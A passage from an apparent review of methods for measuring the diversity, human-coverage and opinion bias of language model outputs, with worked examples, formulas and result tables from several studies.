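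These similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how similar replies with different ideas would be. Random pairs of replies to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2, but those replies have no topic in common, and Jiang and colleagues call this a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was about 0.7, and 20–32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some repetition, but much less than the raw similarities suggest.

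The Vendi Score has the same problem. If eight replies contain eight different ideas but every pair has a similarity of 0.7, the score is about 3, not 8.

Labelling the ideas in replies shows their variety more clearly. Jiang and colleagues described the metaphors for time as two clusters on a plot, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had an LLM label what each of 750 new replies compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% and weavers in 13.6%, with many rarer comparisons. In 2,150 replies from the original study, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. The models were therefore highly repetitive, but they mostly repeated one idea, not two. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Neither study has usable human answers to the same prompt, so nobody knows how many people would have chosen a river.

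Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoids embeddings and judges by asking for one-word answers, which software can count. He put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models eight times each. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and Zeus made up 96% in his category. Asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Even the exceptions were alike. When a model named a condiment other than ketchup, it chose mustard 91% of the time. The one-word format did not cause this, since oak was just as dominant when Parikh removed the length limit. But the test cannot show whether longer replies are equally repetitive.

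Whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, used embeddings to compare three years of releases and found that diversity fell significantly. Qiu and colleagues applied 25 measures to five families of open models, with one release per year from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between different models fell by 10%, in line with Patel and colleagues' result. But the distance based on single sentences rose by 9.6%, and 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly showed models growing further apart. Parikh found no overall trend towards common answers once he separated small models from flagships.

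The evidence is stronger that individual models are repeating themselves more. In Qiu and colleagues' study, 22 measures of variety within a model changed significantly, and 17 of those fell. Qiu and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, which may behave differently.

Asking for variety helps, but often less than diversity scores suggest. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, a score closely related to the Vendi Score rose from 17.4 to 28.9 within each model, but the effective number of different ideas across all the models rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan.

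*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that prompting GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for diversity lowered Self-BLEU by 34% on teaching tasks, but it was still 66% higher than for human-written material. In maths problems, some of the gain came from using a wider range of numbers.

### The policeman and the second left

Repeated plot elements are hard to measure because they can appear in different words and at different points in a story. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the start of a Kafka story in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. In the original, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this ending, and in 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left.

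To measure such echoes, Xu and colleagues cut a story into short segments. After each segment j, a model writes 20 alternative continuations of the story so far. GPT-4 then checks what share of them, pᵢⱼ, contain a plot development like the one in a later segment i. The uniqueness of segment i, which they call its Sui Generis score, is

Σⱼ 0.9ʲ (−log pᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ 0.9ʲ,

summed over all the earlier stopping points. The weights 0.9ʲ give more influence to echoes that appear when the model has seen little of the story. If half the continuations from every point contain the development, the score is 0.69, and if one in 20 does, it is 3.0.

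Xu and colleagues scored 100 stories from an online forum and television plot summaries, along with versions that GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same openings. The human stories scored significantly higher than the models' versions, by more than 6 points in Llama 3's case. A model's story might resemble its own continuations, so they also scored Llama 3's stories against continuations by GPT-4. The scores rose by only 0.6 on the television plots and 1.6 on the forum stories, so the two models largely shared their plot ideas. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

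The exact size of the gap is less reliable. The highest segment scores in one of the paper's examples are 13.82, which corresponds to a probability of one in a million. But if a development appears in none of 20 continuations, we can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 14%. Using more continuations can also change the result. Xu and colleagues built one story by repeatedly choosing the most unusual of 100 candidate segments. Its score matched those of human stories when they used 20 continuations, but fell 6.4 points short of a human story from the same prompt when they used 100.

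### When answers should be the same

A model that always gives the same answer to a factual question is doing its job. Jain and colleagues argue that a variety score is meaningful only if it specifies what should vary, and they divide tasks into eight types:

| Task | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
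| Random choice | Rolling an imaginary die | The outcome |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors 196 has | The method |
| Open design problem | A comfortable, low-energy room | The approach |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, tone, genre and so on |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

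Ignoring these differences can lead to wrong answers. When Jain and colleagues used high temperatures or general requests for diversity on questions with one correct answer, five replies contained two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. They then had the model identify the type of task and ask only for the relevant kind of variety. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet returned to one answer per factual question, and for maths problems the method produced two or three different ways to reach the solution. However, the method depends on identifying the task correctly, which commercial models did about 85% of the time and open models only about half the time.

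The definitions also helped LLM judges agree with people about which replies were different. On 15 pairs for each type of task, all three judges matched the majority of people perfectly for facts, random choices and advice. They did worse on creative writing, where their correlations with people ranged from 0.67 to 0.87 and only one judge beat plain embeddings, which scored 0.79. People also agreed with one another least often on these pairs, so even with a clear definition, they can disagree about whether two stories are different.

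## Measuring coverage against human writing

The variety measures in the last section compare a model's outputs only with one another, so they cannot detect what the model leaves out. A model that lists 50 different uses for a rope, all of them on boats, would score well for variety but miss uses such as a swing, a belt or a clothes line. To find such gaps, we need a reference sample, ideally texts that people wrote in response to the same request.

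Measuring coverage also requires a rule for when an output covers a human text, because two writers hardly ever produce the same story word for word. Usually, the tester embeds all the texts, draws a ball around each human text (all the points within some distance of it), and counts how many balls contain at least one of the model's outputs.

### From images to text

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, trace this idea to image generators. In 2019, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues drew a ball around each real image, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real images. They drew balls around the generated images in the same way and calculated two shares:

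- Precision is the share of generated images that lie in at least one real image's ball. It is low if the generator makes unrealistic images.
- Recall is the share of real images that lie in at least one generated image's ball. It is low if the generator leaves out kinds of image that exist.

Recall can be too high because an isolated generated image gets a very large ball. Suppose the real images are the numbers 1 to 9, the generator makes only 1, 2 and 9, and k is 1. The nearest generated neighbour of 9 is 2, so the ball around 9 has a radius of 7 and contains every real number from 2 to 9. The ball around 1 contains the remaining real number, 1, so recall is 100% even though the generator makes only three of the nine numbers.

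Naeem and colleagues dealt with this in 2020 by drawing balls only around the real images. They defined coverage as the share of those balls that contain at least one generated image. Each ball in the example has a radius of 1, so the generator covers 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, or five of the nine. They also replaced precision with density, which is the average number of balls a generated image falls into, divided by k. This gives a single stray real image with an oversized ball less influence.

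MAUVE, introduced in 2021, groups human and generated texts into clusters by their embeddings and compares the share of each collection in each cluster. It condenses the differences into a single score, which doesn't identify which kinds of human text are missing from the model's output. In 2024, Le Bronnec and colleagues used precision and recall to measure the quality and diversity of language models' writing.

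### A boundary made of human texts

Yang and colleagues built on these methods so that a tester can go back and read the human texts that a model missed. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split the human texts at random into two equal samples, a reference sample and a held-out sample. Draw the same number of outputs from the model.
2. Embed all the texts and simplify the embeddings with principal component analysis, fitted to the reference sample alone. Keep enough components to explain 90% of its variance.
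3. Measure the distance from each reference text to its 15th nearest neighbour in the reference sample. The median of these distances is the radius ε, and every ball has this same radius.
4. Calculate two shares:

LLM Coverage = (reference texts with at least one output within ε) / (all reference texts)

In-Boundary Rate = (outputs within ε of at least one reference text) / (all outputs)

Coverage and In-Boundary Rate are both necessary because a model could raise its coverage by scattering its outputs everywhere, while a model that repeats one ordinary text has an In-Boundary Rate of 100%.

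To illustrate, Yang and colleagues use three model outputs for the rope task: "Lasso cattle", "Create a swing" and "Use it as a lash". They compare these with four human answers:

| Human answer | Output within ε |
|---|---|
| Lasso cattle | Lasso cattle |
| Lasso cows and steer | Lasso cattle |
| Create a swing | Create a swing |
| Wear it as a belt | None |

The outputs reach three of the four human answers, so LLM Coverage is 3/4. Two of the three outputs are near a human answer, so the In-Boundary Rate is 2/3.

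One output about lassoing cattle earned credit for two human answers here. LLM Coverage counts each human text separately, even when several express the same idea, so a model can score well by covering only the popular ideas.

Even a sample of human writing would not cover every reference text. The radius is chosen so that half the reference texts have at least 15 other reference texts in their ball, and another human sample of the same size is almost certain to have a text in any given one of those balls. It is much more likely to miss reference texts with few neighbours. Yang and colleagues therefore measure how much of the reference the held-out human sample covers, treating it exactly like the model's outputs, and use the result as a baseline.

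### Less than a tenth as many people

They ran the procedure on three tasks. The first used 4,000 human suggestions for what to do with a rope. The second used 1,000 lists of ten nouns, from a creativity test that asks for words as different in meaning as possible. The third used 4,000 pieces of Harry Potter fan fiction, each 200 to 250 words long, from the website Archive of Our Own. The models were Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Llama 3.1, Ministral and Mistral Small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. These are the averages over the five models and 50 random splits, with In-Boundary Rates in brackets:

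| Source | Rope uses | Word lists | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, temperature 0.3 | 0.21 (0.97) | 0.22 (0.99) | 0.40 (0.97) |
| Models, temperature 1.0 | 0.50 (0.92) | 0.55 (0.97) | 0.53 (0.96) |
| Held-out people | 0.89 (0.90) | 0.89 (0.93) | 0.89 (0.90) |

Every model covered less than the held-out people on every task. The higher temperature increased coverage a good deal but put a few more outputs outside the boundary. On average, the models' outputs were inside the boundary more often than the people's, so strange outputs don't explain the models' lower coverage. Larger size didn't help; Qwen2.5-7B covered more than the 32-billion-parameter version in five of six comparisons.

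On each task, model output covered less of the reference than a human sample one tenth the size. For rope uses, 2,000 answers from the best combination of model and temperature covered 62%, while 200 human answers covered 63%. For word lists, 500 from the best model covered 67% and 50 from people covered 70%. For fan fiction, 2,000 generated stories covered 55% and 200 human ones covered 66%.

Combining the models did not fill the gaps in their coverage either. When Yang and colleagues divided the usual number of outputs evenly among all ten combinations of model and temperature, the mixture beat the best single combination only on word lists, by one percentage point. When they kept every output, the pool had ten times as many texts as the held-out people wrote, but it still covered only 84%, 89% and 79% as much as those people did on the three tasks.

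Coverage also differs from the variety measured in the previous section. Across the ten combinations, the rank correlation between a model's coverage and the average distance among its outputs was 0.69 for rope uses but only 0.35 for fan fiction. These correlations are rough, with only ten data points, but they suggest that a model's stories can differ more from one another without coming closer to the range of human stories.

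### The centre and the edge

Yang and colleagues also ranked the reference texts from central to peripheral, mainly by their distance from their neighbours and from the middle of the whole sample. They report coverage for the outer 30% of texts. Subtracting this from the total gives the coverage of the inner 70%, for the best combination on each task:

| Task | Inner 70%: people | Inner 70%: model | Outer 30%: people | Outer 30%: model |
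|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rope uses | 98% | 77% | 67% | 27% |
| Word lists | 100% | 89% | 65% | 15% |
| Fan fiction | 100% | 68% | 62% | 26% |

Held-out human writers missed almost no texts in the inner region and about a third in the outer region, where the models missed about three quarters or more. Yang and colleagues conclude that models favour the centre and that their writing is "average" in this precise sense.

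That describes the word lists well, where the gap between people and the model is 11 points in the inner region and 50 in the outer one. It fits fan fiction less well, because the gaps there are 32 and 36 points. The model missed about a third of even the most typical stories, so unusual taste among the human writers cannot fully explain the gaps.

To find out what the missed stories had in common, Yang and colleagues took one split of the data and the model with the highest coverage, Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 1.0. It reached 1,085 of the human texts and missed 915:

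| Feature of the human text | Reached | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Names a Harry Potter character | 89% | 60% |
| Names a place such as Hogwarts | 37% | 18% |
| Uses a term such as Quidditch or Horcrux | 34% | 22% |
| Has characters from outside the series | 10% | 19% |
| Quoted passages per text | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| Share of sentence fragments | 26% | 34% |

The model tended to reach stories that use the books' own characters and places and rely on dialogue, and to miss those that introduce new characters or use fragmentary prose. Romance was about equally common in both groups, at 73% and 72%. Stories about a man and a woman were somewhat more common among those reached (32% against 26%). The other four models showed a difference in the same direction, though for one of them it could easily be chance.

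### How firm the gap is

The size of the gap depends heavily on the radius. With a very large radius, any output reaches every text, and with a tiny one only near-copies count. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with different percentiles of the neighbour distances in place of the median. This table gives the models' average coverage as a percentage of the held-out people's:

| Radius | Rope uses | Word lists | Fan fiction |
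|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 20.5% | 27.3% | 35.5% |
| Median | 39.6% | 43.2% | 52.7% |
| 75th percentile | 59.5% | 62.7% | 70.0% |
| 90th percentile | 75.8% | 81.9% | 82.2% |

Saying that models cover "half" of human fan fiction is therefore misleading without the radius. The finding that models cover less than people do is much more secure. No combination of model and temperature matched people's coverage at any of these radii, or with either of two other embedding models. Every model also covered less than people when each text had its own radius, as in the image research. But with those radii the held-out people covered practically 100% of two of the references, so Yang and colleagues preferred a shared radius.

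Another question is whether texts that are close in embedding space are really alike. Two people and two LLM judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, examined 600 pairs, each consisting of a reference text and its nearest neighbour among either the model's outputs or the held-out human texts. They did not know where the texts came from or how close they were. These are the shares of human–model pairs that they called clearly similar:

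| Task and aspect | Reference text covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Rope: same use | 77% | 23% |
| Word lists: related concepts | 46% | 14% |
| Fan fiction: theme | 52% | 32% |
| Fan fiction: characters or setting | 45% | 19% |
| Fan fiction: style | 43% | 24% |
| Fan fiction: relationships | 40% | 22% |
| Fan fiction: events | 32% | 11% |

Coverage has a fairly clear meaning for rope uses but a much looser one for stories. Only about half of the covered stories clearly shared a theme with the nearest output, and a third shared an event, so a story can count as covered even if the model never wrote anything with its plot. The raters also disagreed a good deal, with an overall kappa of 0.49 and almost the same figure for the two human raters alone. Still, both human raters found more similarity in the covered pairs on every aspect, so the result does not depend on the LLM judges.

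Yang and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with the fan fiction comparison. The model had to write a complete story of 200 to 250 words with no guidance beyond "Harry Potter fanfiction". The human texts come from a site where people publish for fellow fans, and nobody asked them for a story of that length. Some fragments may therefore be missing because of the request, not the model. The model also generated its stories with top-p, one of the cutoff rules that remove variety. The rope task is a closer match, but the models were asked for "feasible" uses, which may have discouraged some odder ideas.

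Each of the three tasks also compares writing by many people with a model's responses to one prompt. The people draw on different memories and interests, while the model gets the same few sentences 2,000 times. The results therefore describe what the models write from a fixed prompt, not everything they can write.

The human baseline may also be slightly too high. Yang and colleagues could not identify who wrote the fan fiction or who took part in the rope task, so texts by one person may have ended up in both the reference and held-out samples. This would raise the baseline because texts by the same person tend to resemble each other.

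Finally, all five models came out between July 2024 and January 2025, and none is large. Parikh's one-word census found strong repetition in much newer models, so the gap is unlikely to have closed completely, but we can't tell from these results how large it is now.

### Coverage of opinions

On questions that divide people, such as gun control, a tester may care more about which opinions the answers represent than about how they are worded. The tester then measures coverage by clusters of opinions instead of individual texts. Researchers call a reply Overton-pluralistic if it represents all the reasonable views on a question. The term comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable. One reply can cover several views, whereas a story usually covers only one part of the map.

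Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, introduced a test of this called OvertonBench. They recruited 1,208 people who were representative of the US population and gave each of them three of 60 questions. The participants wrote down their own view, rated how well replies from eight models represented it, from 1 to 5, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. Software then grouped people who had voted alike. A model covers a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating of the reply is at least 4, and

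coverage = (viewpoints the reply covers) / (all viewpoints found).

The groups come from people's votes, so nobody has to decide in advance which opinions exist. The groups also seem meaningful, since participants approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups.

Participants fell into six groups on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, so its coverage was 0.33. About 66% of participants belonged to those two groups, so the score rises to 0.66 if each viewpoint is weighted by its share of supporters. The other seven models covered none of the groups.

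Adjusted for question difficulty, average coverage over all 60 questions ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Most of the differences between models could be due to chance. Even if a viewpoint counted as covered when any of the eight models represented it, coverage would be only 0.69.

Some of this shortfall comes from very small groups. On a question about firing government workers, the software found 19 viewpoints among only about 60 participants. GPT-4.1 covered just four of them, but about 68% of the participants held those four. The other 15 viewpoints therefore belonged to roughly 19 people.

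The weighted scores are more worrying, because a reply that covered only the largest group on each question would get 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that, with 0.53. The models often failed to represent even the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more in a large group, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. A fair summary of six positions may also leave each group feeling only partly represented, so a low score does not prove the reply left a view out.

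Repeating such a study for every new model would be slow and expensive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each participant's rating from what they had written and how they had rated other replies. Its average error was 0.66 points, hardly better than the 0.70 from averaging the person's other ratings. It did better at ranking whole models (a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results), although it overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the 15 political questions, its predictions placed Grok-4 (0.35) and GPT-5.1 (0.33) near the top and Gemini 3 Pro (0.19) last. Newer models were not consistently better.

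### Breadth without invention

OvertonBench does not penalize replies for including views that nobody holds. A reply could list every real position on gun control along with five invented ones, and its coverage would fall only if the participants felt less well represented. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that a reply can be diverse while including viewpoints that the relevant population does not support. They argue that a claim to represent a range of views needs evidence that those views are valid. The In-Boundary Rate provides a similar check for stories.

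*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduced PluralEval, which compares a model's output with 1,200 Reddit discussions about economics, politics and personal conflicts. Software splits the comments into single opinions and groups those that make the same point. An LLM judge then decides which of these opinions the model's output expresses. Recall is the share of the Reddit opinions that appear in the output, and precision is the share of the output's opinions that match one from Reddit. Mundada and colleagues found that recall fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed, because the models left out opposing views.

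The judge agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 pairs. In a reply to the paper's reviewers, Mundada and colleagues explain that most of the judge's errors came from accepting subtly different opinions on the same topic as matches. This leniency inflates the scores and could hide the fine distinctions between viewpoints. They argue that comparisons between models are still sound because the judge is lenient with all of them, but a model that writes vaguely might benefit more. They have not tested whether people find higher-scoring replies more pluralistic.

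Vague matching is a more serious problem when models are trained for coverage. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for covering a list of reference perspectives. With simple similarity matching, one sentence that reused words from the question could resemble several perspectives at once. They therefore matched each sentence to at most one perspective and each perspective to at most one sentence, and added a reward for not repeating points.

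In the rope example, this rule would pair the model's "Lasso cattle" with only one of the two human answers about lassos, and coverage would fall from 3/4 to 2/4. This stricter rule isn't necessarily better, because if the two human answers express the same idea, the model loses credit for not saying it twice. One-to-one matching works only if the reference contains no duplicates, and Fu and colleagues had to filter theirs first.

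Coverage also doesn't measure how often a model expresses each view, so *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compares proportions as well as coverage for book reviews.

### Models and their own training data

Another kind of reference is the model's own training text. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* compares three families of open models, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with their public training data. The researchers gave a model the first three to five tokens of a passage, had it write the next two to four, and compared these with the real continuation.

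The obstacle is that the data usually contain only one continuation of any particular passage, so there is no set of human alternatives to compare. The paper gets around this by combining many passages. In effect, it calculates the Vendi Score of the complete pairs (opening plus continuation) and divides it by the Vendi Score of the openings alone. If two completely different openings each have two completely different continuations, the pairs score 4 and the openings 2, so there are effectively two continuations per opening. With 20,000 pairs, the results were:

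| Family | Training data | Sampling without a cutoff | Top-p sampling | Always the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 338.6 | 297.3 | 287.3 | 218.9 |
| Pythia | 262.6 | 241.8 | 232.2 | 176.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 260.0 | 238.5 | 229.6 | 179.4 |

The first column of model results is the most informative because it reflects the model's own probabilities. Even there, the range was 8% to 12% narrower than in the training data, so decoding settings do not cause all of the loss.

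This compares range, not coverage. A model could match the score of 338.6 with continuations that never occur in the data, and the score does not identify which continuations in the data the model misses. The continuations are also only a few words long, so the result provides little evidence about plots or opinions.

### What each reference stands for

The same model can have high coverage of one reference and low coverage of another, so the choice of reference decides what a gap means:

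| Reference | Meaning of a gap | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to a creativity test | The model's replies leave out ideas that participants had | Reflects whoever took the test |
| Stories from a fan archive | The model leaves out part of what a community publishes | The writers answered no prompt |
| Opinions of a national sample | Some group does not feel well represented | Applies to one country at one time |
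| Reddit discussions | The model leaves out points that commenters made | Users of the site are not typical of the public |
| Training data | The model's range is narrower than that of its source | Includes text that nobody wants back |

The training data are the natural reference for studying how a model loses variety, but they are a poor target for a product because they contain spam and abuse that developers train models not to write. Samples of people are better for judging whether a model serves its users, provided the people sampled resemble those users. A machine wrote the perspectives in Fu and colleagues' reference and people only reviewed them, so it belongs in neither group. Any view missing from the machine's output had little chance of being added.

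A national sample can still be too broad. A reply might cover most opinions in the United States but few of those within a particular religious community, whose members may disagree about quite different things. Wu and Bodhwani found four studies of viewpoint coverage that met their criteria. All four used a general population, and none measured coverage separately for countries or for groups within them.

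## Measuring bias: comparing the output with a reference, between groups and between versions

A model can cover every position in a debate and still take one of them 80% of the time. Whether that is too often depends on the reference the output is compared with.

Suppose a city is debating whether to ban cars from its centre. A tester asks a model for a recommendation 1,000 times. It recommends a full ban 800 times, a partial ban 150 times and no ban 50 times. The tester could compare this with any of four references:

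- **A population's answers.** In a survey, 50% of residents want a full ban, so the model recommends it too often.
- **A body of texts.** Of the local newspaper editorials on the subject, 80% back a full ban, so the model matches the press.
- **Equal treatment.** The recommendations are the same whatever name the user gives, so the model does not favour one group of users.
- **An earlier version.** The previous version recommended a full ban in 60% of replies, so the model has shifted by 20 points.

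All four verdicts are correct. A survey is the right reference for claims about how well a model represents people, but surveys are expensive and mostly offer a fixed list of answers. Collections of texts are available for open-ended writing such as stories and reviews, but people who publish are not typical of the wider population. Testing for equal treatment requires no outside data, only agreement that some detail of the prompt should not matter, but a model that gives everyone the same bad advice passes. An earlier version is the easiest reference to obtain because the tester can generate as much of its output as they like, but the comparison cannot show whether a change was an improvement.

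### Should a model mirror a population?

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each response as often as a stated population does. This property matters most when researchers use a model in place of people, for example to test a survey before paying for respondents. Sorensen and colleagues argue more broadly that AI systems should reflect the diversity of human views, and that the usual training, which fits a model to averaged preferences, treats disagreement as noise.

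They acknowledge problems with this goal. A model that mirrors a population repeats harmful views as often as people hold them. It is unclear whose views a general chatbot should match, and nobody has data on how people would answer many open-ended questions.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) point out in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that a model also cannot match groups that disagree, at least not all at once. If 80% of one group and 20% of another support a policy, a model that supports it in a share x of its replies is |0.8 − x| away from the first group and |x − 0.2| away from the second. These distances always add up to at least 0.6.

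Mirroring is also an odd way to give advice. A resident who asks once about the car ban gets one recommendation, drawn at random in proportion to its popularity, without knowing that a neighbour got the opposite one. A reply that set out all three positions would probably be more useful. But a tester who sorted replies by the position they take would have to put it in a fourth category that no resident chose, and the model would look badly biased. So although a survey is a good reference for a model that simulates a population, it is a doubtful one for a model that gives advice, and covering the different viewpoints within each reply is a better goal there.

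### Two opposite models with the same divergence

Once the tester has a reference, the simplest comparison is a ratio for each category: the model's share divided by the reference's share. Researchers often condense the differences into one number, and a common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the two shares of category i, and mᵢ is their average, the divergence is

½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ).

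It runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no category in common. Here is the model from the car-ban example next to a second invented model:

| Recommendation | Residents | Model A | Ratio | Model B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Partial ban | 30% | 15% | 0.5 | 40% | 1.33 |
| No ban | 20% | 5% | 0.25 | 40% | 2 |
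| Divergence from residents | | 0.078 bits | | 0.078 bits | |

For Model A, the averages mᵢ are 65%, 22.5% and 12.5%. The two sums are 0.071 and 0.086, and their mean is 0.078.

Both models cover all three positions and have the same divergence to three decimal places, but Model A's replies lean toward the ban and Model B's lean against it. Opposition to the ban appears a quarter as often in Model A's replies as in the survey, and twice as often in Model B's. The ratios show this difference, while the divergence doesn't show the direction of the bias or which category is responsible. The divergence also gives little weight to small groups. A model that never expresses a view held by 1% of people, but is otherwise accurate, has a divergence of only 0.005 bits.

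Ratios are unreliable for rare categories. If Model A's 5% came from five replies out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its share would run from 1.6% to 11.3%, and the ratio could be between 0.08 and 0.56. With 50 replies out of 1,000, the range for the ratio would narrow to between 0.19 and 0.33.

A divergence is still useful for ranking many models or summarising results over hundreds of questions. Some software returns its square root, which would be 0.28 in this example, so it helps to check which version a study uses.

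### Surveys as a reference

The best-known comparison with a population uses OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in the Pew Research Center's US surveys. For each question, they took the model's probabilities for the answer letters, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. They compared this distribution with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups.

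They did not use the Jensen–Shannon divergence or anything like it, because survey answers usually have an order. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "not at all", but a measure that ignores the order treats both as completely wrong. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting each step along the scale as 1. With N answers, their score is

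alignment = 1 − distance/(N − 1).

The model that answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, while the other is three steps away and scores 0. In the car-ban example, turning the residents' answers into Model A's means moving 15 points from "no ban" to "partial ban", then 30 points from "partial ban" to "full ban". The distance is 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45, so the alignment is 0.775.

"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested nine models and found that, on most topics, their opinions differed from those of the US public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Training on human feedback tended to widen the gap and moved models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of its probability to approving of Joe Biden, a far more lopsided result than in any survey of the public. All the models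 represented some groups poorly, including people over 65. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group made its answers only modestly more representative of that group.

These models are very old, so the method matters more than the results. Santurkar and colleagues also caution against treating the score as a target, because an exact match with US opinion may not be desirable.

The way a tester elicits the distribution can matter as much as the choice of model. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways. They read off the probabilities of the answer letters, asked the model to write a string of 30 answers as if sampling from a group, or asked it to state the percentages outright. They measured error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between shares. (Models A and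 B both score 0.30 on this measure, so it doesn't separate them either.)

GPT-4's average error was 0.550 with letter probabilities, 0.278 with a string of 30 answers and 0.229 when it stated the percentages. The strings are at a disadvantage because even 30 perfect draws from the true distribution would have an average error of 0.115. Giving every answer an equal share would have scored 0.363, so GPT-4 could describe a group's opinions fairly well, but its letter probabilities were less accurate than equal shares. The models' probabilities for "H" were also badly off for a biased coin, even when the prompt stated the chance of heads.

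Meister and colleagues conclude that letter probabilities underestimate how well models match human opinion. That is right if the question is what a model knows. But if thousands of users each ask once, the probabilities determine the answers they get, so a tester mapping a model's output should care about the worst of the three figures.

### Book reviews with every aspect but few perspectives

Multiple-choice questions show which answer people pick, but not what they would write. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* applies the same idea to free text, using Goodreads reviews of 100 books. The reviews date from 2017 or earlier, so no language model wrote them.

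For each book, Majer and colleagues took 1,500 human reviews, split 1,000 of them into sentences, and clustered the sentences by their embeddings. Each cluster is an aspect, such as a remark about how long the author takes to write a book. They kept the other 500 reviews for comparison. They had five small models write 100 reviews of each book and assigned every sentence to the nearest suitable cluster. They then measured, for each book, the share of human aspects that appear at least once in the model's reviews and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the human and model distributions over aspects.

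The clusters seem meaningful. Given four sentences from one cluster and one from another, GPT-4.1 picked the odd one out 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the test's difficulty, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Majer and colleagues also measured what they call a perspective, the combination of aspects in a whole review. Suppose one person writes four sentences about a book's ending, and another writes four about its characters. A model writes two reviews, each with two sentences on the ending and two on the characters. The model covers both aspects in the same proportions as the humans, so the divergence is zero, but neither of its reviews resembles either of the human ones. To detect such differences, the researchers counted how many sentences in each review fell in each aspect, then grouped the reviews of each book into five clusters based on these counts.

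They tried three set-ups: a plain prompt at a temperature of 0.7, the same prompt at 1.5, and a prompt that gave the model a different persona for each review. This table shows the change from the plain prompt to the personas:

| Model | Aspects covered | Aspect divergence | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4% → 65.5% | 0.33 → 0.26 | 35.9% → 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% → 92.2% | 0.25 → 0.17 | 31.7% → 38.4% |
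| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8% → 97.9% | 0.22 → 0.12 | 28.5% → 33.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7% → 75.6% | 0.23 → 0.23 | 43.4% → 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3% → 69.1% | 0.27 → 0.24 | 38.4% → 44.4% |

Personas worked very well for Gemini and Llama. For the two OLMo models, raising the temperature covered more aspects (83.8% and 74.4%) than personas did. Gemini with personas covered nearly every aspect, but in different proportions from the human reviews (a divergence of 0.12). Majer and colleagues found that rarer aspects remained underrepresented. Some of the divergence may be due to chance, because two samples of human reviews would also differ, and the study does not report by how much.

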